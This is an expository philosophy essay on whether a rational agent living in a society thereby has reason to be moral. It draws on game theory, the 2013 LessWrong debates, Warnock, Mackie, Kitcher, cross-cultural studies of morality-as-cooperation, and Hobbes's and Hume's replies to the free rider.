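# Does social rationality alone move agents toward morality?

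## What is the claim, and what do its terms mean?

Morality is at least partly a matter of how members of a society treat one another: whether they keep promises, leave each other's property alone, refrain from violence and do their share of common work. Some people reason that if morality exists to regulate conduct in a society, then a rational agent who lives in one already has all it needs to adopt morality, with no prior sympathy, conscience or religious faith. An agent here is anything that has goals and acts on them. Whether the inference works is a question for metaethics, the branch of philosophy that studies what moral judgements are and what hold they have on people. The question also draws on game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

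Suppose a woman settles on a small island where everyone fishes the same lagoon. She reasons well and has no particular feeling for the islanders. Within a few months she knows the rules: nobody takes more than twenty fish a day, whoever finds a drifting net returns it, and people who promise to crew a boat do so even if the weather turns bad. She also knows what the rules are for, because the older islanders remember the year the stock collapsed. Does she have reason to stop at twenty fish? Does she have reason to believe that taking thirty would be wrong, and not just that the islanders call it wrong? Does she have reason to care whether her neighbours eat next winter, apart from any harm their hunger would do her?

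There is little doubt that the newcomer can learn the rules. The philosopher Catherine Wilson writes that she learned civil conduct through instruction, observation and other people's approval or disapproval, and that she could ignore these lessons only by living as a hermit. If she had behaved like an arrogant great man, she would have saved herself some effort until people got fed up and excluded her. This is a good description of how someone learns the rules and what happens to people who flout them. But someone could accept all of it and still wonder what the newcomer should do on a foggy night, when nobody can count her fish.

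### The argument in steps

As a list of premises, the argument runs like this:

1. Morality is a system for regulating conduct among agents whose preferences differ.
2. Agents who live in a society need such a system.
3. Rational agents who live in a society can see that they need it.
4. Rational agents who see this update toward morality.

So a rational agent who lives in a society will update toward morality, and social life plus rationality is enough.

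Premise 1 is a version of the social regulation thesis, the claim that morality is, or exists as, a system for regulating conduct among the members of a society. This is stronger than the claim that regulating conduct is one of the things morality does. Traffic law and protection rackets also regulate conduct, so on the weaker claim the newcomer could see the need for regulation and adopt some scheme for it without adopting morality.

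Premise 2 is ambiguous. The islanders as a group need a catch limit, since without one the lagoon empties, but it doesn't follow that each islander needs to keep to it. If everyone else stops at twenty, the lagoon will survive one person who takes thirty, and that person will eat better. Economists and philosophers use the term "free rider" for someone who benefits when others follow a rule but breaks it when doing so is to their advantage. A free rider can fully accept premises 1 to 3.

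So the argument depends mostly on premise 4, where the word "update" is ambiguous. People normally speak of updating beliefs when new evidence comes in. The newcomer has certainly acquired new beliefs about how the island works. It is a separate question whether what she wants should also change, the way her estimate of the fish stock changes after a bad week.

Some defenders of the argument go beyond these four premises. They hold that rational agents who reason well would come to share certain values, whatever they started out wanting (the convergence claim), and that shared social value is the only value on which they would converge. The agents would all come to value living together on workable terms, while their ambitions and their tastes in food and art would stay as varied as ever. Convergence on social value doesn't support the claim that agents would converge on nothing else, or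 vice versa. Perhaps they would all come to value knowledge as well, which would make the second claim false without affecting the first.

A related claim, the sociality condition, often accompanies the argument. It states that an agent has reason to be moral only if it lives among others whose conduct affects it and who are affected by its own. This makes society necessary for having such a reason, whereas the argument above needs society and rationality together to be sufficient. Someone could think that a hermit has no reason to be moral and that many rational people in crowded cities also have none when they can get away with acting immorally.

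### The 2013 discussions

The argument appeared in roughly this form in 2013 on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, in comment threads about whether rational agents would agree on morality. These exchanges were informal, and many were pseudonymous. They are useful because commenters stated the argument compactly and others quickly objected, but they aren't evidence that the argument is sound.

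Part of the background was a dispute over what agreement among minds could prove. *No Universally Compelling Arguments in Math or Science*, a post from that year, points out that some possible minds reject even the simplest rules of logic. It concludes that no argument in any field would persuade every possible mind, so the lack of such arguments should trouble us no more in ethics than in physics. One commenter replied that people who worry about this mean only arguments that would persuade any sufficiently sane and intelligent mind. The convergence claim needs only this narrower kind of argument. One of its defenders, PrawnOfFate, required even less, writing in *All of PrawnOfFate's Comments + Replies* that it would be enough if a clear majority of rational minds converged.

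PrawnOfFate started from the claim that societies of rational agents need ethics to regulate their conduct, and that there is no need for morality where there are no agents. Other participants kept answering with examples about AI. This baffled PrawnOfFate, because the AI systems of the day weren't sophisticated enough to live in societies of their own, and so were poor models of the kind of entity to which morality is relevant. If there were an artificial society, whether its members evolved ethics unprompted would be relevant evidence.

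The fullest statement of the argument came in an exchange where one participant challenged another to define morality, name a moral fact, and describe a process by which two agents would come to agree on it. The second defined morality as a means by which communities act in accordance with all their members' preferences, and gave the wrongness of murder as the moral fact. In the process they described, agents do not want to be murdered, so each has an interest in an arrangement under which everyone refrains from murder.

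Read literally, the definition is impossible to satisfy, because preferences conflict and a community cannot act on all of them. The same participant soon gave a more workable version, in which "should" means in accordance with some arrangement for resolving those conflicts. The arrangement might be utilitarian (do what best satisfies preferences overall), deontological (follow a set of duties) or something else. This still leaves a lot open, because two arrangements can both settle every dispute over the lagoon but divide the fish very differently.

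The questioner objected that an agent much stronger than the rest has nothing to gain from the bargain, and that some agents might not mind being killed. The defender replied by narrowing the claim to agents who are interested in settling moral questions and have the same facts, and added that creatures with a different biology might arrive at a different morality. The questioner answered that this restricts the claim to agents who already agree about what morality is. That answer looks right for present purposes. The hard case is a rational newcomer who has no interest in settling moral questions with her neighbours, and the argument needs to explain how she would acquire that interest.

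In the comments on the "universally compelling arguments" post, another participant listed three conditions under which agents will need morality in a broad sense: they live in a society, their interactions can be painful or pleasant for each other, and they have limited resources to assign. Someone else said the list left out a major constraint, that the agent have as little power as an average citizen. The newcomer on her island meets all four conditions. But these are conditions for needing a morality, so they support premise 2, and a reader could agree that all four hold and still doubt premise 4.

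In reply to PrawnOfFate, one respondent disputed premise 4, writing that values are not claims and goals are not propositions. The forum's stock example was an agent that wants only to make paperclips. Such an agent could work out every true theorem, including those of ethics, and go on making paperclips. Participants knew the general version as the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal.

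### What "social rationality" can mean

Much of the disagreement in those threads comes from different meanings of "rational". PrawnOfFate counted freedom from bias and arbitrariness as part of rationality, while many of the critics meant skill at getting whatever one wants. "Social rationality" could mean at least three things.

Strategic rationality means pursuing one's own ends well among agents who respond to one's actions. Those ends needn't be selfish; a famine charity can bargain with a shipping company as strategically as the company does. Collective rationality means choosing what is best for a group, judged as if the group were one agent. Reasonableness means being willing to act on terms that others could also accept.

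These differ in the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known example in game theory. Two players each choose once whether to cooperate or defect, without knowing the other's choice. On the island, cooperating means stopping at twenty fish and defecting means taking more. The table lists A's payoff first and B's second, and each payoff represents everything that player cares about in the outcome.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
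|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. So A does better to defect whatever B does, and the same is true for B. They end up with 1 each when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is the game's only equilibrium, meaning a pattern of conduct from which no agent gains by departing alone. Mutual cooperation isn't an equilibrium, because either agent could get 5 by defecting.

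Pavel Panchekha argues on his blog that society is worse off when everyone is rational, even though each individual gains by becoming rational, either by starting to defect on cooperators or by ceasing to cooperate with defectors. He proposes to call whatever a world of many agents needs beyond rationality "morality". He is using "rationality" in the strategic sense, and in that sense he is right about the one-shot game. Someone who means collective rationality by the word would describe the same outcome as two people failing to be rational.

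The difference shows up most sharply if A knows in advance what B will do.

| | If B will cooperate | If B will defect |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic rationality | A defects (5 against 3) | A defects (1 against 0) |
| Collective rationality, adding the payoffs | A cooperates (total 6 against 5) | A cooperates (total 5 against 2) |
| Reasonableness | A cooperates | A may defect |

Collective rationality and reasonableness have different implications for how to treat a known defector. An agent who maximises the total payoff will cooperate with him and get nothing, since 0 and 5 add up to more than 1 and 1. (This depends on adding the payoffs. An agent who judged the group's good by its worst-off member would defect, because then nobody gets less than 1.) A reasonable agent doesn't have to cooperate with him. Both players could accept the rule "We both stop at twenty", but "A stops at twenty while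 B takes what he likes" is not acceptable, at least from A's position. It is hard to say how much a reasonable person should put up with from an unreasonable one, but reasonableness doesn't obviously require her to let him exploit her.

### What might change when an agent updates

The newcomer updates toward morality if her conduct, her moral beliefs or her final ends change in a moral direction. A final end is something an agent wants for its own sake. Her neighbours' welfare is a means if she wants them to have fish because hungry neighbours steal, but a final end if she would want them to have fish even after moving away for good.

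A fine can change what agents do without changing their ends. Suppose the islanders fine anyone who exceeds the limit. If every offender is fined, a fine of more than 2 units makes cooperation the better choice whatever the other player does, because it lowers the payoffs for exceeding the limit from 5 to below 3 and from 1 to below 0. If only half of offenders are caught, the fine has to exceed 4. In either case a player now does what the rule requires, but she wants exactly what she wanted before, so she will take thirty fish if the islanders stop checking.

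Suppose instead that there is no fine, but she comes to care about the other player's payoff for its own sake, giving it a weight *w* relative to her own. Against a cooperator, cooperating is now worth 3 + 3*w* to her and defecting is worth 5, so she cooperates if *w* is above two-thirds. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 5*w* and defecting is worth 1 + *w*, so she cooperates if *w* is above a quarter. With a weight above two-thirds, she therefore keeps to the limit whatever the other player does, even in the fog. Strictly speaking, she is no longer in a prisoner's dilemma, because the payoffs have to include everything she cares about, and that now includes the other player's payoff. She is exactly as good at strategy as before, since strategic rationality is a matter of serving one's ends and only her ends have changed.

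Moral belief is harder to define, because two different beliefs can be called moral. The newcomer may believe that the islanders forbid taking thirty fish, which is a fact about the islanders that a visiting anthropologist could record. Or she may believe that taking thirty fish is wrong. Commenters on *No Universally Compelling Arguments in Math or Science* disagreed over this distinction. One said that the paperclip-making agent knows what is moral and just doesn't care. Another replied that its "knowledge" is only an ability to predict humans, who do the valuing and approving. Some people expect intelligence to produce the second kind of belief. The series of forum posts that opens with *Morality as Cooperation Part I* argues that many moral truths follow from first principles by reasoning that any intelligent agent should be able to follow. Even if that is so, an agent that has followed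 the reasoning has so far changed only its beliefs about what is true.

Internalists and externalists about motivation disagree about whether the change of mind would move the agent to act. Internalists hold that a sincere moral judgement necessarily brings some motivation to act on it, though perhaps not enough to outweigh hunger or greed. Externalists deny this necessary link. They hold that a person can sincerely judge an act to be wrong and feel no motivation to avoid it, and that most people are moved by some further desire, such as a desire to do right. Externalists can therefore allow for the amoralist, an agent who knows what morality requires and is not moved by it. Internalists usually say that such an agent isn't really making moral judgements.

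Internalism probably helps premise 4 less than it seems to. If a sincere judgement always brings motivation, the newcomer would need nothing more to get from belief to motivation. But an agent with no motivation then hasn't yet made the judgement, so anyone who wants to persuade her must find the motivation while bringing her to the belief, instead of afterwards.

### How the answer shifts with the reading

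The claim could be that strategic rationality will change an agent's conduct, or that it will change her final ends. The first reading is fairly modest and often plausible, since a clever newcomer will mostly keep the rules if the islanders watch, remember and punish. The second is bold, because skill at serving her ends doesn't by itself give her new ones. She may still acquire them through habit or affection, but neither of those is rationality. She may also come to care because the islanders are good at spotting people who only pretend to, so that she does better by actually caring, but this can happen only where pretence fails.

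Reasonableness has nearly the opposite problem. Hardly anyone would dispute that a reasonable newcomer will stop at twenty fish as long as the others do, whether or not there is fog. But someone who is willing to act only on terms her neighbours could accept is already a good part of the way to morality, so the question becomes why a rational agent must be reasonable. Collective rationality faces the same challenge, since the newcomer can calculate what would be best for the island and still ask why she should choose as if she were the island.

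It is therefore easy to defend the argument by changing what "rational" means from one premise to the next. Premise 3 requires only that the newcomer see that the island needs a catch limit, and strategic rationality is enough for that. Most people hope premise 4 will establish that she keeps to the limit when no one is watching. Reasonableness would be enough for that, but nothing in the four premises shows that a strategically rational agent must also be reasonable.

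## Is morality a device for regulating conduct in societies?

The argument's first premise was that morality is a system for regulating conduct among agents whose preferences differ. Whether this is true depends on what "morality" means. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Morality*, the word has a descriptive and a normative sense. In the descriptive sense, a morality is a code of conduct that a society or group puts forward, or that an individual accepts for her own behaviour. In the normative sense, morality is the code that all rational people would put forward under specified conditions. Some philosophers require only rationality, while others add impartiality or a restriction on what people believe.

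The entry compares morality with food. People eat some things that don't nourish them and refuse others that would, so the things they regard as food have little in common. One can still ask what they would regard as food if they were rational and fully informed. Similarly, the moralities of actual societies might have little in common even if there is a code that every rational person would endorse, or they might overlap a great deal even if there is no such code.

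An outsider can accept any descriptive account of a society's morality without drawing conclusions about how she should behave. A historian, for example, can describe the Spartan code in detail without feeling that she should live by it. But someone who accepts an account of morality in the normative sense is committed to regarding some behaviour as immoral, perhaps including behaviour that tempts her. The newcomer to the fishing island starts out in the historian's position, and the argument is supposed to lead her to accept morality in the normative sense.

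If "morality" has its descriptive sense throughout, the early premises are plausible, since the island has a code, the code regulates fishing, and the islanders need something like it. But the conclusion is then that the newcomer adopts the code of whatever society she lands in, however cruel. If the word has its normative sense throughout, it is nearly true by definition that rational agents endorse morality. But premise 1 then asserts that there is a code all rational people would endorse and that this code is a system of social regulation, which facts about how islanders manage a lagoon can't establish. The argument seems most convincing to a reader who takes the early premises descriptively and the conclusion normatively, but it then needs a further step to connect them.

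### What morality might be for

Philosophers who hold a version of the social regulation thesis usually try to supply that step by saying what morality is for. G. J. Warnock, in *The Object of Morality* (1971), began from what he called the human predicament. Resources are scarce, people are often ignorant or irrational, and above all they don't care enough about one another, so things are liable to go badly. Warnock held that the object of morality is to make this predicament less bad, chiefly by countering people's limited sympathies. He didn't think force alone could do this, because whoever directs the force needs good dispositions too. His remedy was for people to become disposed to help others, to treat them fairly, and not to harm or deceive them.

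J. L. Mackie, in *Ethics* (1977), accepted much of this. He also denied that there are objective values, so he thought people have to make morality rather than discover it. One of his examples is a prisoner's dilemma in which two soldiers hold neighbouring posts against an attack. If both stay, they will probably hold out until relief comes. If both run, the enemy breaks through and each is less likely to survive. But a soldier who runs while the other stays has the best chance of surviving, and the one he deserts has the worst. Both would do better if someone chained them to their posts. Mackie suggested that a tradition of honour and loyalty can keep soldiers at their posts as chains would.

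In both accounts the device works by changing what people want or are willing to do. The newcomer lacks Warnock's good dispositions and Mackie's sense of honour when she arrives. Even if she sees that the device is useful, a defender of premise 4 still needs to explain how seeing this gives her those dispositions.

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt's definition of morality goes beyond dispositions to include values, norms, institutions, technologies and evolved psychological mechanisms that together "suppress or regulate self-interest and make cooperative societies possible". One objection in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that some moralities are dysfunctional and don't do this. A possible reply is that many hearts fail to pump blood properly, but pumping blood is still their function. The entry's more serious objection is that theorists who define actual moralities by their function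 often seem to describe what morality in the normative sense would do. Haidt distinguished the two senses in *The Righteous Mind* (2012), where he offered his definition as descriptive and warned that, as a normative definition, it would give high marks to fascist societies and cults that cooperate well.

Philip Kitcher tries to get from the descriptive sense of morality to the normative one. In *The Ethical Project* (2011), he argues that early humans could respond to each other's needs, but only unreliably. These failures of altruism caused quarrels, and making peace took a great deal of time. Ethics began as a remedy, when groups agreed on rules and their members learned to hold themselves to them. According to Michael Smith's *Function and Truth in Ethics*, Kitcher regards this account as empirical and denies that the function of ethics is to discover ethical truth. Yet Kitcher thinks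 the account supplies everything needed for a theory of ethical truth, rather than debunking ethics. On this view, roughly, a rule is correct if societies would adopt it and keep it as their codes got better at serving their function.

This proposal offers a way to cross from one sense to the other, but it relies heavily on the word "better". A code is better in the proposal's sense if it remedies failures of altruism more effectively. Someone who minds such failures only when they affect her can agree that the code has improved in this sense and still see no reason to follow it.

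### Sixty societies

The anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry has turned the thesis into a testable theory, which he calls morality-as-cooperation. It holds that morality is a collection of biological and cultural solutions to the problems of cooperation that recur in human social life. *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) lists seven types of cooperation, drawn from evolutionary biology and the game theory of situations in which both sides can gain.

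The theory traces family values to help for relatives. Genes that lead an animal to help its kin will spread if the help gains more copies of those genes than it loses. The theory traces group loyalty to coordination problems, in which everyone would gain by acting together but needs to know what the others will do. Reciprocity, which includes both gratitude and revenge, comes from the prisoner's dilemma and similar games, in which a policy of cooperating only with cooperators can limit free riding.

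The other four types are ways to settle a conflict over something without a damaging fight. Rivals can display their strength and let the weaker one give way, which the theory connects with two sets of virtues, bravery and deference. If they can divide the thing, they can share it, which gives rise to fairness. The shares follow bargaining power, so they are equal only when the parties are equally powerful. Rivals can also leave the thing with whoever had it first, which corresponds to respect for property.

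The theory predicts that people everywhere will regard all seven kinds of behaviour as morally good. Curry and colleagues tested this in a stratified random sample of 60 societies from six regions, using ethnographies from the Human Relations Area Files. The archive has at least 1,200 pages on each society, and at least one trained ethnographer with a working knowledge of the language had stayed in each for more than a year. A search for material on ethics and norms produced 3,460 paragraphs from 603 sources.

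Two authors read every paragraph and recorded whether it presented any of the seven behaviours as good or bad. A third coder, who didn't know the hypothesis, independently coded the 1,426 paragraphs that seemed relevant. Their initial agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.58, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. For fairness, kappa was only 0.14. The three coders then discussed their differences until they agreed on every case.

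The behaviour counted as good in 961 of the 962 observations. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia. According to one ethnographer, they admire open stealing because it shows that the thief isn't afraid of other people's aggression. Seven other paragraphs indicate that the Chuuk also approve of respecting property.

The score of 961 out of 962 is less surprising given the coding rules. A mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" counted as moral approval. The property category covered not stealing "from your group at least", so a society that punishes theft at home and celebrates raids on its neighbours would count as support for the theory. Under these rules, it would have been hard for many paragraphs to be coded as negative. Still, the coders were looking for counterexamples, and they would presumably have noticed a society that thought returning favours was wicked.

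The study provides weaker evidence about how common each value is. On average, the coders found 4.4 of the seven values in a society, and they found fairness in only nine of the 60 societies. The other 51 may still have valued fairness, because the ethnographies often praised sharing but the coders counted only cases where dividing something settled or prevented a dispute. The coders also found more of the seven values in societies with more paragraphs in the archive (a correlation of 0.43), which suggests that many gaps reflect what ethnographers happened to write down. Research on moralising gods has had similar problems. According to *Gods are watching and so what?*, a study of supernatural punishment in 15 cultures, work that codes ethnographic databases suffers from systematically missing data, unrepresentative samples and outdated coding schemes. The stratified sample of 60 societies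 helps with representativeness but not with missing data.

### Two hundred and fifty-six societies

Hand-coding is slow, so Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, used a computer to count words. With five colleagues, they listed words and phrases for each of the seven values and the corresponding vices, expanded the lists with a lexical database, and removed false matches. The family list includes "clan" and "cousinly", for example, and the property list includes "birthright" and "first come first served". They then measured what share of the words in 9,653 paragraphs about ethics belonged to each list. The paragraphs came from 256 societies, including the original 60.

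The table shows how many societies had each value according to the human coders and according to the word counts.

| Value | Hand coding, 60 societies | Word counts, same 60 | Word counts, other 196 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping family | 78% | 88% | 78% |
| Helping one's group | 73% | 95% | 88% |
| Reciprocity | 72% | 88% | 69% |
| Bravery | 53% | 92% | 78% |
| Deference | 58% | 92% | 81% |
| Fairness | 15% | 58% | 43% |
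| Respect for property | 90% | 85% | 76% |

(The figures for bravery aren't quite comparable, because the 2024 list also covers generosity.)

In the 60 societies that both methods covered, the word counts gave higher figures than human coding for everything except property. Alfano and colleagues acknowledge this and attribute it to false positives. For family values, human coders found 138 relevant paragraphs out of 2,436. The word-count model caught 110 of them but also flagged 469 others, so fewer than one in five of the paragraphs it flagged were relevant. The researchers report that their models agreed with the human coders about 80% of the time, but a model that labeled every paragraph as irrelevant to family values would have agreed with them 94% of the time. They argue that the result extends to the other 196 societies because the errors should be about the same size there, so the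 true figures should be roughly what they were in the original 60.

A bigger limitation is that counting words can't distinguish "helping your family is good" from "helping your family is bad". The researchers acknowledge this but say it probably isn't a major problem, because the hand-coded study found approval in 99.9% of cases. The 2024 study shows that ethnographers who write about ethics use words connected with these topics nearly everywhere, but it relies on the hand-coded study for evidence of approval, so it isn't an independent test of whether people everywhere approve of cooperation.

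The researchers also read some of the paragraphs themselves and found apparent counterexamples. Bedouin could be proud of stealing an enemy's cattle. An ethnographer reported that the !Kung San of southern Africa, who weren't in the original 60, did not value fighting, had no ideal of brave, aggressive masculinity, and regarded violent-tempered and proud men as misfits. Alfano and colleagues suggest that such cases reflect competition between the seven values rather than outright rejection of one of them. That seems right for the cattle thieves, who are admired for their courage. The ethnographer's account of the !Kung fits this explanation less well, because it reports that an ideal was missing and doesn't mention another that outweighed it.

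### What universal praise leaves open

If people in every society praise all seven kinds of cooperation, then cooperation is part of every society's morality, but it may not be all of it. The psychologist Paul Bloom argued in his comment on the 2019 paper that to show that morality is cooperation, one also has to show that people don't moralise other things. The study wasn't designed to find that out, because coders looked for seven behaviours and didn't count moral judgements about anything else. The researchers did notice other moral concerns in the material, including laziness, honesty, chastity, hospitality and the behaviour that gods and ancestors expect of people.

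Bloom's own candidates were the treatment of the dead, sex, and hitting people. When people are outraged at a man for having sex with a pig, he wrote, they are hardly upset that he is a bad cooperator. Curry and colleagues replied that sexual morality may turn out to be cooperation about sex. They argued that adultery breaks an exchange of exclusivity for resources, and that bestiality suggests a man can't attract a mate and so is a shameful display in the competition for mates. They also suggested that disposing of corpses is a public health matter, and that Indians may refuse to kill cows because they think of cows as family.

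Some of these explanations, which are presented as hypotheses for further work, could be true. But the theory includes seven broad kinds of cooperation, and an ingenious defender could probably connect almost any rule with one of them. The more easily the theory accommodates new cases, the less each case supports it.

The philosopher David Wong agreed that fostering cooperation is a core function of morality, but thought that morality also promotes ideals of character and of a worthwhile life, which can require more than cooperation. For example, Confucians admire rituals partly for the grace with which people perform them. Curry and colleagues answered that humans have many goals and that, according to their theory, only the cooperative ones are moral. This answer protects the theory from Wong's examples only because it defines morality as cooperation from the start.

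The theory may also include too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry raises doubts about whether Curry can distinguish morality from law and other systems that reduce conflict by solving coordination problems. The codebook for the 2019 study counts adopting local conventions as a form of group loyalty. The island might have a rule about which side to pass on when two boats meet. The rule would solve a coordination problem, but few people would say that passing on the other side is immoral in itself, as sinking a neighbour's boat would be.

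All of this evidence concerns morality in the descriptive sense, since an overlap among the codes of 60 societies is a fact about what those societies put forward. The overlap is good evidence for premise 2 because it suggests that people who live together face the same few problems everywhere. But the behaviours that won approval include revenge, favouring one's own group and obeying superiors, and we can ask whether any of them deserves approval. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci asked this about respect for private property in a world divided between the poor and multibillionaires, as New Atlas reported. His question would make no sense if universal praise settled what is right.

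### Other accounts of the function

The psychologists Peter DeScioli and Robert Kurzban think moral judgement has a different function: helping bystanders choose sides in disputes. When two people quarrel, others usually take a side. If they always support the stronger party, they create a bully whom nobody can resist. If they support their friends and relatives, the two camps may be evenly matched and the fight gets worse. But if everyone sides against whoever broke a rule, they end up on the same side without always giving power to the same person. What the rule forbids doesn't matter much for this purpose, as long as everybody knows the rule and can tell who broke it.

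This would explain why many moral rules seem to benefit nobody. Kristopher Smith and Kurzban made this argument in a comment on the 2019 paper. They wrote that a ban on selling kidneys prevents exchanges that would benefit both parties, and that people oppose such sales because they regard the body as sacred. They also cited an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as the other before the two shared the proceeds. The player who had worked more thought it fairer to divide the money in proportion to work, and the other thought equal shares were fairer. Curry and colleagues replied that their theory predicts self-serving morals, because people will prefer whichever cooperative arrangement benefits them most. So the experiment is consistent with both views. The kidney case is harder for them to explain. They attribute it to the side effects of old strategies in new circumstances,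 which is possible, but someone trying to protect the theory would say the same.

On the side-taking view, morality would still be a social device, so a weak version of premise 1 could still be true. But the newcomer would only need to know the island's rules and condemn whoever the others were about to condemn, and she could do both while still taking thirty fish in the fog.

Other philosophers question how anyone could know what morality's function is. Nicholas Smyth, in *The Function of Morality* (2017), observes a near-consensus among philosophers that morality exists to reduce social tensions and so help a society secure its members' well-being. He thinks the practices, beliefs and dispositions people call morality have far more complex functions than this. He mainly objects to inferring what morality does now from how it evolved. Present-day culture differs in many relevant ways from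 the culture in which morality supposedly emerged, so a trait that kept the peace in a small band of foragers may do something else in a city where most people are strangers. M. J. Cain, in *What is the Function of Morality?* (2019), is also sceptical of the dominant view that morality is for cooperation.

Smyth's criticism applies most strongly to Kitcher, because Kitcher bases his account on the lives of early humans. It applies less to Warnock and Mackie, who argued from scarcity and limited sympathy, which still exist. The criticism also weakens the comparison between moralities and hearts. Biologists can say what a defective heart is for because hearts have kept the same function, and it isn't clear that moralities have.

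### From a function to a reason

Suppose these doubts are mistaken, and morality's function is to make cooperative life possible. That would help to explain why societies have moralities, but it wouldn't by itself give any particular person a reason to take part. Similarly, the function of advertising is to sell things, which explains why there is so much of it, but understanding this gives a shopper no more reason to buy.

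Unlike advertising, which serves the advertiser, the catch limit also serves the newcomer, as a defender could point out. But she can still gain by exceeding the limit while others keep to it. Mackie's soldiers are in the same position, since each would agree to a plan that chains them both but would free himself if he could.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, someone who believes in morality in the normative sense must think that rational people would put forward a certain code, but need not think they would always be motivated to follow it. Many philosophers hold that moral requirements are also requirements of reason. But Henry Sidgwick despaired of showing that reason requires people to choose morality over self-interest, and Bernard Gert held that acting morally is always rationally permissible but not always rationally required. Philippa Foot seems to have thought that a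 reason to act morally must come from an agent's own commitments or interests, and that some agents might have neither.

If Foot was right, knowing the purpose of the catch limit gives the newcomer no reason to keep to it on a foggy night unless doing so benefits her or furthers something she already cares about. The most obvious reason is her own long-term interest, since she has to go on living among people who may find out that she broke it.

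## Does self-interest among other agents give reason enough to be moral?

Thomas Hobbes thought that long-term interest was reason enough to keep agreements. In *Of Other Laws of Nature*, the fifteenth chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), he answers an imaginary opponent called the Foole. The Foole accepts that breaking a covenant can be called injustice. But he thinks everyone has to look after his own preservation and contentment, so he doesn't see why it would be against reason to break a covenant when doing so benefits him. He is thinking especially of prizes that would put him beyond other people's power, such as a crown that an heir could gain by killing the king. The newcomer to the fishing island could raise the same objection about ten extra fish.

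### What Hobbes and Hume concede

Hobbes thinks that mutual promises aren't covenants when neither side has any security that the other will perform. So the Foole's question arises only if the other party has already done his share, or if some power can make people do theirs. Hobbes then argues that a lucky outcome doesn't make an action reasonable if a man could foresee that it tended to his own destruction. Breaking covenants is like this, because nobody can hope to survive by his own strength or wit without confederates. A man who breaks his covenant declares that he thinks it reasonable to do so. Others will then accept him as an ally only by mistake, and he can't reasonably count on their mistakes to keep him safe. Hobbes says the same of rebellion, because a usurper can't reasonably expect to succeed, and if he does, he teaches others to overthrow him.

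Hobbes concedes a lot in this reply. He takes "against reason" to mean against a person's benefit, which is the Foole's own standard. He also admits that some breaches turn out well and that some cheats remain in society because others don't recognize them as cheats. According to *The Fool's Heart and Hobbes' Head*, the two views are very close, since the Foole uses Hobbes's own principle of self-interest.

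So they disagree mainly about the odds, which vary by case. If exile means death, even a small chance of discovery is too great a risk to take for ten fish. If the worst penalty is a week of cold looks, the risk may be worth taking. Hobbes also assumes that a man who breaks his covenant declares something by doing so, but the newcomer declares nothing if she takes thirty fish in the fog.

Hobbes also did not think that this kind of prudence makes anyone just. Later in the chapter, he describes a just man as one who takes all the care he can that his actions are just. Someone who refrains from wrongdoing out of fear may be "guiltless", but his will still follows the apparent benefit of what he does. The reply to the Foole therefore gives the newcomer at most a reason to be guiltless.

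A century later, in the *Conclusion* of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume considered a more careful opponent. Hume thought that nearly all the virtues serve the interests of the people who have them. Temperance protects their health, good manners make them welcome, and kindness is pleasant in itself and earns other people's goodwill. Justice is the possible exception. A "sensible knave" accepts that no society could survive without respect for property, but he notices that a particular dishonest act could make him much richer without doing much damage to society. Unlike the Foole's murderous heir, who stakes everything on one crime, he follows the general rule and takes advantage of the exceptions.

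Hume admits that it will be hard to satisfy a man who thinks this reasoning needs an answer. He then gives three reasons to be honest anyway. Decent people dislike treachery too much for any profit to outweigh it, and they value their peace of mind. Knaves plan to cheat moderately and in secret, but they tend to meet a temptation they can't resist and lose their reputation for good. Even a knave who is never found out has given up the enjoyment of a good character for "worthless toys and gewgaws".

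Two of these reasons work only for someone who already cares about honesty. The point about overreaching appeals to self-interest, but it relies on weakness of will. It wouldn't apply to a knave with perfect self-control, and the argument from social rationality is supposed to apply to agents who reason well. Hume therefore concedes more than Hobbes does, and he doesn't claim to have an answer that the knave would accept.

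### How much the future has to matter

Both replies rely on what other people will do later, and game theorists can calculate how much this has to matter. Suppose the newcomer and one neighbour play the prisoner's dilemma every day. As before, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. The neighbour cooperates until the newcomer defects, and then he defects for good. Game theorists call this strategy GRIM. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the mathematician John Nash described it in his comments on a 1950 experiment in which two people played the game a hundred times.

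Let *d* be the weight she gives to each day's payoff relative to the day before. If she always cooperates, she gets 3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − *d*). If she defects today, she gets 5 now and 1 on every later day, which adds up to 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Multiplying both sums by 1 − *d* shows that cooperating is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5(1 − *d*) + *d*, or

*d* ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

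By defecting, she gains 2 today and loses 2 every day after that. If each day counts half as much as the one before, all the later losses together equal today's gain.

The weight *d* can reflect impatience, the chance that the two won't meet again, or both. If there is an 80% chance that they will meet tomorrow, and she values a fish tomorrow at 90% of a fish today, then *d* is 0.72 and she should cooperate. If the chance of meeting is only 40%, *d* is 0.36 and she should defect. The encyclopedia entry mentions that people have used this reasoning to explain why villagers are more courteous than city dwellers and why customers tip better in local restaurants.

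If both players know which round will be their last, in theory they never cooperate. In the last round they have no future cooperation to protect, so both defect. Nothing they do in the round before can change that, so they defect then too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. Real people rarely behave like this. In long games of known length, they play much as they do when the end is uncertain, except in the last few rounds.

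We have assumed so far that the neighbour notices every defection, but in fog he will probably miss some. Let *c* be the chance that he notices a defection, and suppose that they carry on as before if he doesn't. Defecting still gains her 2 today, but the loss of 2 a day afterwards now has only probability *c*. She therefore does at least as well by cooperating if *d* is at least 1/(1 + *c*).

| Chance that the neighbour notices | Weight needed on the next day |
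|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.67 |
| 10% | 0.91 |
| 1% | 0.99 |
| 0% | no weight below 1 is enough |

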